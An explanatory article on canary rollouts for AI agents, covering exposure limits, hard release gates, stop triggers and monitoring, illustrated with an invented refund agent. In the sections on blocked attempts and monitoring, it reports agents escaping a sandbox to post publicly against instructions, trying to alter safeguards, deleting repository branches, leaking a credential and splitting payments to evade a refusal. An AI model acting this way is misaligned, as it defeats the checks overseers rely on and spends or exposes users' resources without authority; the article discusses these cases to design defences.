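# Canary rollouts of AI agents: exposure limits and automatic stops

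## What is a canary rollout, and what changes when the release is an AI agent?

In a canary rollout, engineers give a new version of software a small share of the real work for a limited time, leave the rest with the old version, and compare the two before deciding whether the new one should take over. Web companies have done this for well over a decade, and some companies now release AI agents the same way. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, and chooses each step based on what the last one returned. The agent version under trial is the *candidate*, and the version it would replace is the *incumbent*.

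The name comes from coal miners, who carried caged canaries underground because toxic gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* for a description of the technique and summarizes two companies' versions of it. Facebook showed new releases to its own employees first. IMVU, a social network, used an early form of the automatic stop, in which software monitored business figures and withdrew a release when they worsened by a statistically significant amount.

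*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives the standard definition of canarying, which is deploying a change to only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating the result. The part that gets the change is the canary, and the rest of the service is the control. The two have to run at the same time. If engineers switch everyone over on a Monday and compare the result with the weekend before, they measure the difference between Mondays and weekends along with the difference between versions.

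The chapter's example shows how a small share of traffic limits the damage. Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests that reach it. Releasing it to 5% of traffic adds an overall error rate of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, that is 1,000 failures, compared with 20,000 in a full release. But on a chart of the whole service, the 1% can pass for ordinary noise, so monitoring has to count errors separately for each version to reveal the 20% failure rate.

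This calculation assumes uniform load and counts only failed requests. A footnote in the chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks, and that exclusion matters a great deal for agents. Cutting traffic to 5% makes a leak less likely during the trial, but doesn't make the leak smaller if it happens. This is one reason agent releases need hard gates, which are requirements that a candidate must meet or its release is blocked or stopped, however well it does otherwise.

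### From shadow run to full release

A canary is usually a middle stage in a longer release process. Before it, engineers can do a *shadow run*, in which the candidate works on copies of real inputs and its actions have no effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, with the model running beside the existing workflow and staff at first recording its outputs without acting on them. During a shadow run, the candidate's *exposure* (the amount of real work, people, data or money it can affect) is zero as long as the candidate stays isolated from live systems.

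Isolating an agent takes extra work. Testers can discard a web server's response to a copied request, but an agent's second step depends on what its first tool call returned, so a tool that does nothing must still return something plausible. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, Google requires every system that may be touched by the agents that help run its infrastructure to offer a dry-run mode, which predicts the outcome of an action without carrying it out. If isolation fails, a test can have real effects. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system might trigger calls to card providers, who would then charge actual customers.

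During the canary, the candidate handles a small share of real tasks, with real effects. *Staged expansion* then raises that share in steps as long as the results remain acceptable. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb of starting at 0.1% of user traffic and multiplying by ten every 24 hours, which reaches 1% on the second day, 10% on the third and 100% on the fourth. The small early stages are suited to detecting obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests, since subtler problems need more traffic to detect. At *full release* the candidate becomes the new incumbent. This leaves no control group, so any later comparison has to be between results before and after the release.

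Google's workbook describes canarying as effectively an A/B test. *Canary Release* recommends keeping the two separate, which seems the better advice for agents, because a candidate can win an A/B test and still fail a canary. The A/B test measures which variant better serves some purpose, while the canary checks for a *regression*, a result worse than the incumbent's or worse than a fixed requirement permits.

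### What counts as a release of an agent

For most web services, a release means new code or new configuration. An agent has more parts that can change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts: the model, the prompt and policy settings, the persistent memory, the tools, the orchestration logic (the code that runs the steps and passes results between them) and the governance constraints. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, gives a similar list for the baseline that a team should be able to return to, including permissions and approval policies as well as prompts and tools. On either account, a team that changes any of these parts has made a new candidate, even if the model stays the same.

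A new sentence in the prompt can warrant a canary, as a new model does, because an edit that looks harmless can help one task and badly hurt another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each kind of task. Firmer instructions about output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey appended a set of general-purpose rules to the user's prompt, one model's passes on a task of answering from supplied documents, with citations, fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. The test was small and the models were weak by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about larger systems.

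A case from a commercial product points the same way. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, a coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which needed a new model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. It reversed the change on April 7.
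- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the line came out on April 20.

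Each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so their combined effect looked like a general decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in user feedback. The obvious remedy is to keep separate counts for each configuration. To that end, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the exact version of the model, prompt, tool wrappers and policy for every agent run. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might trade off against the model's intelligence.

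Permissions belong on the list because a candidate with the same model and prompt as the incumbent, but one new right to edit customer records, can do damage that the incumbent could not.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, with illustrative figures throughout, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent takes on 20,000 tasks a day, and each lasts 20 minutes. In that time it reads the order, checks it against the shop's rules and may ask the customer a question. It then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to a member of staff.

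Three limits apply. The agent may act only on the orders of the customer whose request it is handling, and it needs human approval for any refund above $50. The payment service, a separate system, pays out no more than $100 per task, whatever the agent requests. This last limit holds even if the model, the prompt and the permissions are all wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out the same principle for Google's infrastructure tools, which must enforce their own safety limits whether the caller is a person or an agent. The payment service does not enforce the $50 rule, however, so an unapproved refund of $80 would go through.

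The shop now has a candidate and gives it a 5% canary. The decision to assign a new task to the candidate is called *admission*. The shop admits 1,000 tasks a day to the candidate and leaves the other 19,000 with the incumbent. If the candidate mishandled 20% of its tasks, 200 customers a day would be affected, compared with 4,000 after a full release. Those 200 mishandled tasks are 1% of all tasks, as in the web example.

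### Where the web pattern stops fitting

The refund agent may respond to the same request by paying the first time and asking for a photograph the second. Commey notes that outputs can differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. These differences grow over many steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents that start from the same point and take different valid routes, one searching three sources and another ten. A single bad refund is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is worse than the incumbent, although it may be conclusive evidence that the candidate broke a rule. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) likewise concludes that monitoring has to separate true regressions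 from run-to-run variation. The agent's work also changes over time, as it would for the shop after a holiday season, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that canary methods for models under such changing conditions have had little formal study.

Agent tasks also take longer than web requests, which finish in seconds. *Canary Release* puts the length of a web canary at minutes or hours. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google says the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. The refund agent's tasks take only 20 minutes, so its canary can easily meet that minimum. But if an agent spends two days on a task, a three-hour canary would show only how tasks begin. Stopping is also harder when tasks take time to finish. If the candidate's 1,000 daily tasks arrive evenly, about 14 are in progress at any moment (1,000 × 20 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day). An *admission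 stop* automatically halts new assignments, but those 14 tasks keep running until someone decides separately what to do with them. Anthropic had a similar problem when updates to its research system reached agents partway through their work. Its engineers now run the old and new versions side by side while they gradually shift traffic to the new one.

*Canary Release* describes rollback for a web service as simply sending users back to the old version. For an agent, *rollback* restores the incumbent's configuration but doesn't reverse what the candidate has already done, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Lonkar proposes compensating actions, which are second transactions that offset the first, and asks teams to identify the effects that have no remedy before they enable the candidate. An overpaid refund can be recovered if the customer cooperates, but showing someone another customer's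 home address can't be undone. Lonkar accepts an ordinary traffic split for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests a shadow run or human approval for one that changes records or sets off outside processes. This advice rests on reasoning, since Lonkar tested the framework's statistics in simulation and never ran it on a real agent. It does fit Google's practice of starting its production agents with human approval and widening their authority later. Because the risk depends on what the agent can do, a percentage of traffic is a poor measure of exposure by itself. A team can also limit which tools the candidate has, how many calls it makes and which data it reaches, and can set an exposure cap, a fixed maximum that holds whatever the monitoring shows.

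An agent's memory can carry an error from one task into later ones. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes between tasks, and the candidate wrongly records that a product is always refundable. Every later task that retrieves the note inherits the error. Google's *Testing for Reliability* distinguishes faults where a request runs into broken code from faults where a request damages data that a later request will read. Most bugs in ordinary software are the first kind, and their number grows in proportion to traffic. The second kind is harder to reproduce, because the failing request succeeds when engineers leave out the earlier ones. If both versions share a memory store, the incumbent reads the bad note too, so the control gets worse along with the canary and the comparison shows no difference. Separate stores prevent this, and checking both versions against fixed requirements catches a decline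 they share.

All of this assumes that the candidate stays the same from the first task to the last, but some agents revise their own prompts or tool settings from experience. If the refund agent rewrote its prompt after 400 tasks, the day's remaining 600 would test a different agent that had passed none of the pre-canary tests. Lonkar therefore requires a frozen candidate, and treats any version that arises during the trial as a new candidate unless the team can justify a separate method for learning in live use. Commey points out that model providers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version, so the team also needs a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Memory is harder to freeze, because an agent that keeps notes changes with every note. A workable compromise is to freeze the rules for what the agent may write, keep and retrieve, start the canary from a saved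 copy of the memory, and log each new entry so that engineers can trace a change in behaviour to the note that caused it.

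## What makes a check a hard gate?

A hard gate is a check whose failure no other result can make up for. Decision research calls this kind of criterion non-compensatory. If the refund agent pays a large refund without the approval it needs, faster service and happier customers don't offset that. *Soft metrics* such as cost and handling time allow trade-offs. Within limits set beforehand, a team may accept an agent that costs slightly more because it resolves more requests.

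The difference matters when a team has to combine several results into one decision. Suppose the shop runs its canary for a day, and 50 of the candidate's 1,000 tasks involve refunds above $50, which need human approval. The candidate gets approval for 40 and pays the other 10 without it. The shop scores both versions out of 100 on four measures and releases any candidate whose weighted average is at least 85. All figures are illustrative.

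| Measure | Weight | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 0.5 | 85 | 93 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 80 | 90 |
| Cost | 0.1 | 80 | 85 |
| Large refunds paid with approval | 0.2 | 100 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 86.5 | 89.0 |

The candidate passes and beats the incumbent. It would still have reached 85 if it had paid 20 of the 50 refunds without approval. If the shop had divided by all 1,000 tasks, the candidate would have scored 99 on the last measure and 92.8 overall.

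A conjunction is a rule that requires every condition to hold. If the shop requires a score of at least 85 for requests resolved *and* no unapproved refunds above $50, the candidate fails. It would have failed with even one such refund.

Breaking the rule may even have raised the candidate's other scores, because an agent that doesn't wait for a member of staff is faster and may finish more requests. Task success alone can therefore hide a violation. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, an agent with no guardrail finished 37.8% of its tasks unsafely, meaning that it completed the work but violated a constraint.

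### When a weighted score acts as a gate

A weighted score can act as a hard gate, but only with settings that rule out any trade-off between checks. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) considers detectors that each return 1 for a problem and 0 for none. The score is the sum of the weights of the detectors that fired, and the system refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. If each detector fires alone in some case, this rule always gives the same result as requiring every check to pass if and only if the threshold is above zero and no greater than the smallest weight, so that any single alarm is enough for a refusal. With a higher threshold, the problem with the smallest weight can occur alone and get through.

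Zabolotnii compared a weighted score with a conjunction, which blocks an action if any check raises an alarm, on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. The score used example settings from a software vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, so no single alarm could trigger a block. Of the 63 faults that called for a block, the vendor's settings let through 56 and the conjunction none. A weighted score tuned in hindsight matched the conjunction in every case. Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the checks, so the conjunction's perfect result is weak evidence about real agents. On 79 faults that another company's model wrote without seeing the checks, the conjunction and the tuned score let through the same 35, because neither rule can act on a fault that no check reports.

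Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software, combines a weighted score with gates. According to *How canary judgment works*, its default judge compares the canary with a baseline on each metric, scores each group of metrics by the share that pass, and takes a weighted average of the group scores. A group of ten metrics with one failure still scores 90 out of 100. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* warns about this and recommends marking essential metrics as critical, so that one serious failure sets the whole score to 0.

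Missing data can weaken this arrangement. By default, a metric without data is left out of the score, and a group with no data counts as 100. The canary fails automatically only if half or more of the metrics lack data, although a team can specify that a metric must have data. For the refund agent, a broken approval log could leave the score unchanged. Under Zabolotnii's conjunction, an unknown result on a mandatory gate counts as a failure.

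### Two formal release rules

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, admits a candidate to a canary only if all of these hold:

- On at least one primary objective, the candidate beats the incumbent by a margin δ that the team fixed in advance.
- On every protected capability, it is worse than a fixed reference version by no more than a tolerance ε.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on tool permissions, data access and resources, or a requirement for human approval.

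For the margin and the tolerance, the lower end of the confidence interval has to meet the threshold, not just the average. Suppose the shop wants a gain of 2 percentage points in requests resolved, and the candidate shows a gain of 4 with a lower bound of 1. The result is inconclusive, and the incumbent stays. Lonkar asks teams to record an inconclusive result separately from a rejection, since the candidate may only need more data, collected under a plan made beforehand.

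The mandatory checks have no margin, and a high task score can't compensate for failing one. Lonkar keeps them separate because averages dilute rare catastrophes. With scores between 0 and 1, one disastrous task among 1,000 lowers the average by at most 0.001. Lonkar accepts learned classifiers as an aid in sorting cases, but not as the only enforcement of a rule whose violation is unacceptable.

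Comparing every release with the same reference version prevents a slow decline. If each release could instead be 1 point worse than its predecessor, ten releases could lose 10 points without any of them failing the check. With a fixed reference, the total permitted loss stays at 1 point. A team that replaces the reference must test the new one against the old, and any loss it accepts in that test adds to the total.

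*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that an Italian IT firm uses when assessing clients' question-answering systems, which draw on retrieved documents. Each check has one of three modes. A failure in *observe* mode only appears in the report, a failure in *review* mode sends the case to a person, and a failure in *block* mode blocks the release. Failing any check on a fixed critical list blocks the release even if that check is set to observe. The list includes checks for leaks of personal data or secrets and for prompt injection (text in the input that tries to take control of the model). One blocked case blocks the whole version, even if that version compares well statistically with the previous one.

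To be a hard gate, the shop's approval rule would need to be on the fixed list. An ordinary check in block mode would also enforce the rule, but only until someone changed the setting.

AGO also rules out promotion when evidence is missing, allowing only manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable". The published formula guarantees this only when a case has no results at all. If one check out of ten produces no result, this protection depends on the software recording the gap as a failure. AGO does this for malformed output from a language model acting as judge, which it also sends to a person.

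### What the tests measured

Neither part of AGO's published evaluation tested the fixed list. One part tested language models as judges of whether an answer follows from its sources, using 1,200 examples from a public benchmark. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, would score the supported one higher about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. All of its output was well formed, so normal operation would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's rate was 78%, but it ranged from 62% to 88% across subject areas. Both models are old by now, but the case for checking a judge in each new domain doesn't depend on them. AGO lets a judge block releases only after such a check.

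The other part simulated the statistical comparison between versions, using 20 to 200 test cases per version. The old version's true pass rate ranged from 80% to 90%, and the new version's was 5 points lower, the same or 5 points higher. With 200 cases, AGO's stricter setting promoted 22.2% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% for a simple rule that promoted any version whose observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old one's. AGO's setting also blocked 23.8% of the versions that were equally good or sent them to review. A comparison that promotes more than one in five worse versions is a poor safeguard against a serious violation, which is a good reason to have the fixed list as well.

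Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a real system, a marketing assistant built from several agents, through four weeks of internal releases. Each build had to meet five thresholds:

- at least 80% of tasks successful
- at least 90% of research conversations with their context preserved
- 95% of responses within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- at least 80% of answers that needed a source citing one

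Builds that met all five targets were promoted. If any score fell below 70% of its target, the build was rolled back. If the miss was smaller, the build was put on hold and the engineers decided what to do.

Of 38 runs, the gate promoted 36, held none and rolled back the first two, in which only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. Both of those runs had 100% task success, and a plain average of their four percentage scores would have been about 87%. When Maiorano recomputed the decisions without the source requirement, both builds passed. Removing the safety requirement changed no decisions, so the study offers no evidence that the safety threshold catches bad builds.

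Maiorano's rule also shows that a non-compensatory check can still tolerate some failures. No other score can make up for a safety pass rate below 95%, but a build can fail one safety test in twenty and still be promoted. In 34 of the 36 promoted runs, the safety pass rate was between 96% and 98%. If the same threshold were applied to the refund agent's approvals, it would allow two unapproved payments out of 50. Ten unapproved payments, a pass rate of 80%, would lead to a hold rather than a rollback, because the rollback threshold for safety is 66.5%.

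Maiorano also had two people judge 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of cases, and the lower figure is no better than chance given how often the raters passed or failed responses overall. The gate had failed 20 of the responses, 16 of them only for being too slow, which the raters couldn't see from the text. This partly explains the disagreement, but the study still doesn't establish that the gate's verdicts reflect what users would care about.

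Both studies concern decisions made before live exposure. Maiorano's builds ran in a staging environment, and AGO's method scores a prepared set of test cases. A failure at that stage delays the team, whereas the same failure in a canary has already reached a customer. The decision rules apply to a canary more readily than the measured error rates do, because live tasks differ from test cases and people may judge their outcomes late or never.

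### Two meanings of regression

Meeting a fixed requirement and matching the incumbent are separate tests, and a candidate can pass one while failing the other. Suppose a rule forbids paying large refunds without approval, and the incumbent does so in 12 tasks out of 1,000 while the candidate does so in 10. The candidate is no worse than the incumbent, but it still breaks the rule. If instead the incumbent resolves 94% of requests, the candidate resolves 91%, and the shop requires 85%, the candidate meets the requirement but may still be worse than the incumbent. One documented case is enough to prove that the candidate broke the refund rule, whereas its lower resolution rate could be due to chance.

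Spinnaker's critical metrics measure only differences from a baseline. A metric fails if the judge finds a difference at 98% confidence and the change exceeds any limit the team has set. A metric for unapproved payments therefore passes if both versions make them at the same rate. Maiorano's gate uses only fixed thresholds, so a metric can decline without failing. Task success fell as low as 91.5% during the study, but every build stayed above the 80% minimum. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests, because the question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, but acknowledges that only a fixed set of questions could confirm this.

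The refund agent needs both kinds of check. If the incumbent breaks the same rule as the candidate, the shop should still block the candidate, but going back to the incumbent leaves customers with the same fault, which the shop then has to fix separately.

### Does zero tolerance make release impossible?

A team that adds enough requirements may never release anything. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, show how quickly this happens with statistical requirements. Under one of their rules for Spotify, a change ships only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric is shown not to worsen by more than a set margin. Suppose each guardrail test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change. With ten independent guardrails, the chance of clearing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To raise the chance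 of clearing all ten to 80%, each test needs a chance of about 98%, which takes much more data. Lonkar's simulation also needed more data to accept good candidates reliably. Where the scoring method was unbiased, the rule accepted 52.6% of the good candidates with 5,000 observations in each sample, and all of them with 20,000.

A gate that a single event can trigger can be even harsher if it covers ordinary mistakes. AGO's fixed list includes violations of the required output format, and one blocked case blocks the version. If a good system got the format wrong in 1% of answers, independently each time, it would have about a 13% chance of completing 200 test cases without an error (0.99²⁰⁰). Its chance of completing the shop's 1,000 daily tasks without an error would be less than 1 in 20,000.

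The objection is sound for broad requirements, but teams should keep zero tolerance for violations that are narrow, verifiable and serious. "Treat customers well" is too vague for anyone to prove a violation. A formatting slip is easy to verify but rarely serious. An unapproved refund above $50 is narrow, easy to verify from the payment record and the approval log, and serious because the agent has spent money without authority.

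Rules of this kind are also the easiest to enforce in code, which largely answers the objection. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) give approval for refunds above $50 as an example of a commercial constraint. They studied the written requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks such as validating a tool call before it runs. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Any candidate with that record would fail a zero-tolerance gate. Better models reduced violations but did not eliminate them. On one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

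If the shop's payment service checked for an approval before paying, it would block unapproved refunds that the candidate attempted. An unapproved payment would then mean that the check had failed, which should be rare and is serious enough to justify stopping a release.

Enforcement need not make agents less useful. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, task completion stayed level or improved, possibly because the agent can learn from a refused call what went wrong and try something else. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a similar gate on simulated airline customer service. The ratio of the success rate on five attempts in a row to the rate on a single attempt rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The benchmark already counts many violations as failed tasks, because they leave the booking database in the wrong state, so blocking them helps the score. On retail tasks the gate had the opposite effect, which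 the paper attributes to the order in which the agent made changes.

The remaining quarter of the requirements in the study by Hong and colleagues can't be enforced this way, and a learned guardrail probably isn't a good substitute. In *OSGuard*, the strongest guardrail reduced unsafe completions only modestly and didn't change the share of tasks completed safely. AGO's review mode suits these requirements better than a block because a person looks at each suspected failure before anyone stops the release.

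Even a well-chosen gate can cause harm. Zabolotnii points out that a system that refuses whenever it is unsure can delay care or deny service. In a canary the harm is usually smaller, because customers still have the incumbent. It is greater when the candidate contains an urgent fix. If the incumbent is showing customers other people's addresses and the candidate fixes that, blocking the candidate lets the leak continue, and the shop has to stop it another way, such as by cutting off the incumbent's access to addresses.

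## Which events should stop a canary, and how are they detected?

A hard gate sets a requirement, but a program can stop a canary only if someone has defined how it will detect a failure. The rule against unapproved refunds above $50 doesn't specify which records the program should compare, how often, or what should stop when they don't match. These details belong in a *stop trigger*, a defined event or threshold that causes an admission stop. To define one, a team must choose a signal, a detector that observes it, a threshold for the alarm and a scope for the stop. Lonkar also requires that someone have explicit authority to stop the canary. The survey by Ge and colleagues describes a study of customer-management software that connected such alerts to a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent.

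### One refund, from request to stop

Suppose the shop has put a permission check in front of the payment service. The check rejects any refund above $50 unless it finds an approval for the same order and amount. If the check itself crashes, the call goes through. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, chose the same setting for their checks on a simulated airline-booking agent, so that a faulty check would not block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in a benchmark but risky with real money, as this trace shows (times and amounts are illustrative):

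1. At 10:00 a customer asks for an $80 refund on a broken lamp, and the shop admits the task to the candidate.
2. At 10:08 the candidate requests the payment without asking a member of staff for approval.
3. A brief network fault cuts the permission check off from the approvals database. The check crashes, and the call goes through.
4. The payment service pays the $80, which is below its own limit of $100 per task, and reports success to the candidate.
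5. The payment service logs the task number, agent version, order and amount. The software around the permission check logs the crash under the same task number.
6. At 10:09 a separate program, which compares payments with approvals every minute, finds no approval for this payment. It raises the alarm, and the controller stops admissions.

The shop sends the candidate a task every 86 seconds, so at most one more customer reaches it between steps 4 and 6. The shop needs the separate program to detect the problem because the payment succeeded and the candidate's own record shows nothing wrong. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of failures left the booking database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error, so a monitor that watched only for errors would have missed them.

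The log also has to show what happened after the request. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, the minimum record includes who started the task, which agent acted, what it tried to do and where, which approvals the action needed, the outcome of the control checks, and what changed as a result. If the shop logged only the candidate's requests, the entry for this $80 refund would look the same whether or not the permission check had stopped it.

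### Blocked attempts and completed violations

The lamp refund is a *completed violation* because the payment went through. If the permission check had rejected the call at step 3, it would have been a *blocked attempt*, and the shop would have lost nothing. One completed violation of a hard gate is enough to stop admissions.

Blocked attempts are harder to judge, because each one shows a control working and they can be common. In the airline tests, GPT-4o mini was blocked at least once in 83 of 250 runs, and the newer GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250. If every blocked attempt stopped admissions, a candidate with GPT-5.2's rate would last about six tasks on average. Ordinary work should produce fewer blocks, because the benchmark's tasks tempt agents into breaking rules, but stopping at every block would still end many canaries that had done no harm. An agent can also respond well to a block, for example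 by asking a member of staff to approve the $80 refund after the check rejects it.

However, a block protects only the route that its check covers, and a persistent agent may find another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company had told to post its results only on Slack, although the public benchmark it was working on asked for a post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted on the public GitHub repository. An hour is long enough for an alarm to prevent the violation if the model's first attempts to get around the sandbox are recorded and trigger the alarm.

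So the shop should let most blocked attempts pass as ordinary events and stop admissions in these cases:

- The candidate tries to get around a refusal. After the check rejects $80, for example, the candidate requests two refunds of $40 on the same order.
- The candidate tries to change the permission check, the log or the monitor. No refund requires this, so a single attempt is enough.
- The same harm is possible by a route without a check. If the database refuses to show another customer's address but the search tool might return it, the refusal offers little reassurance.
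- The share of tasks with a blocked attempt rises above a limit that the shop set beforehand.

This share should count tasks with blocked calls rather than the calls themselves, because one confused agent can produce many blocked calls. The 83 airline runs contained 132 rejections, and on one task the agent kept making calls that the same rule rejected and never finished.

### A catalogue of stop triggers

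Some events that should stop a canary have already happened at AI companies. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes one case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Other events come from tests and lists of risks. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, ran 12 agents through 1,072 simulated work scenarios and counted the runs in which an agent called a tool that the scenario defined as unsafe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists bypassed approvals among the typical failures of AI assistants and recommends measuring how often an agent violates its tool permissions.

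The table below applies these events to the refund agent. The last column gives the origin of each event. The signals, detectors, thresholds, scopes and figures are invented for illustration.

| Event | Observed signal | Detector | Threshold | Scope of the stop | Origin of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed action without required approval | Refunds on one order total more than $50, with no matching approval | Program that compares payments with approvals every minute | 1 order | All admissions to the candidate | *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* |
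| Access to another customer's data | The database returns a record whose customer number differs from the task's | Check inside the database | 1 record | All admissions; the candidate also loses access to customer records | OpenAI's list of failure classes |
| Write outside the permitted resources | A change to anything except the task's own order | Change log of each connected system | 1 change | All admissions; the candidate also loses write access | Anthropic's incident log |
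| Disclosure of a credential | A password or access key in an outgoing message or file | Scanner on everything the candidate sends | 1 credential | All admissions; staff also replace the credential | Anthropic's incident log |
| Use of a forbidden tool | A completed call to a tool that is not on the candidate's list | Gateway that passes calls to the tools | 1 call | All admissions | Jia and colleagues' scenarios |
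| Loss of the audit log or monitor | No test entry for 2 minutes, or a payment with no log entry | Separate watchdog program | 1 gap | All admissions; if both versions share the log, staff also decide about the incumbent | Constructed; OpenAI lists deliberate tampering |
| Evasion of a refusal | Smaller payments that add up to an amount the check refused | Program that totals refunds per order | 1 task | All admissions | Constructed |
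| Rise in blocked out-of-scope attempts | Tasks with at least one blocked attempt | Gateway that passes calls to the tools | More than 10 of the last 200 tasks | All admissions | *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (as a measure) |
| Harmful outputs | Threats, abuse or dangerous advice in a message to a customer | Model-based judge, then a person | 1 confirmed case, or 10 suspected in 200 tasks | All admissions | Constructed |
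| Rise in spending | Refunds paid by the candidate in one hour | Running total in the payment service | More than $2,500 | All admissions | Constructed; OpenAI lists runaway costs |

The first row counts refunds per order because two $40 payments on the same order would each fall below the $50 limit if counted separately. The spending threshold works only because it is lower than the most the candidate could pay in an hour. At about 42 tasks an hour and no more than $100 each, that maximum is roughly $4,200, so spending would never reach a $5,000 threshold. The thresholds for rates also need a statistical test to allow for chance.

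Every event in the table stops all admissions to the candidate, even when the fault seems to lie in a single tool. OpenAI's guide advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected so that useful work can continue. But in a canary, the incumbent can take the new tasks, so a broad stop does little harm beyond delaying the trial. For a narrow stop, the shop would need to know how far the fault extends, and it seldom knows that in the first minutes.

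### When the monitoring fails

The shop can't tell from a lack of alarms whether the candidate has committed no violations or the monitor has stopped working, so it has to treat missing data as a stop trigger. It should treat a crashed check the same way. In the refund trace, nothing enforced the $50 rule from step 3 onwards, so the candidate could have made any number of unapproved payments before the network recovered. If the shop keeps the setting that lets calls through when a check crashes, each crash should at least stop new admissions.

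A watchdog program can detect a failed monitor by sending it a harmless test event every minute and raising an alarm if the event doesn't appear in the log. A better test includes a fake violation that never reaches the payment service, because the log can keep accepting entries after the program that reads it has stopped. The watchdog should run on separate equipment so that one power failure doesn't stop both it and the monitor.

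Test events won't reveal a logging gap that affects only some calls. To find one, the shop can compare two independent counts. If the payment service recorded 40 refunds from the candidate in the last hour and the agent log contains 38, two refunds are missing from the log. The missing entries may be harmless, but until someone finds them, the shop can't be sure what the candidate did.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a log that exposes later tampering. The AEGIS program sits between an agent and its tools. It signs each log entry and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was never written, though, and AEGIS doesn't record calls that bypass its software. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain, so the deletion can go unnoticed unless a copy exists elsewhere.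 The comparison with the payment service covers all three gaps, at least for payments.

Agents themselves can cause missing data. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind some safeguards and in some cases try to alter them. The candidate should therefore not have permission to write to the log's storage or restart the monitor.

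### Rules, judges and people

The shop can use three kinds of detector. A *deterministic check* is code that applies a fixed rule to a call and the relevant data. A *model-based judge* is a language model that classifies the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. In *human review*, a person makes that judgment. The task counts in the table are illustrative and apply to the refund agent.

| | Deterministic check | Model-based judge | Human review |
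|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Milliseconds, before the call runs | Before the call, or up to 30 minutes after the task ends | Minutes if the agent waits, up to a day for a daily sample |
| Tasks admitted before the alarm | None | None before the call; up to about 28 after the task | Up to 1,000 with a daily sample |
| Coverage | Calls that pass through the check, and rules that code can decide | Anything in the record, including sequences of actions | Anything, but only for a small number of cases |
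| Typical errors | The same error every time the same case occurs | Errors that vary with the kind of case | Missed violations, especially after many routine approvals |

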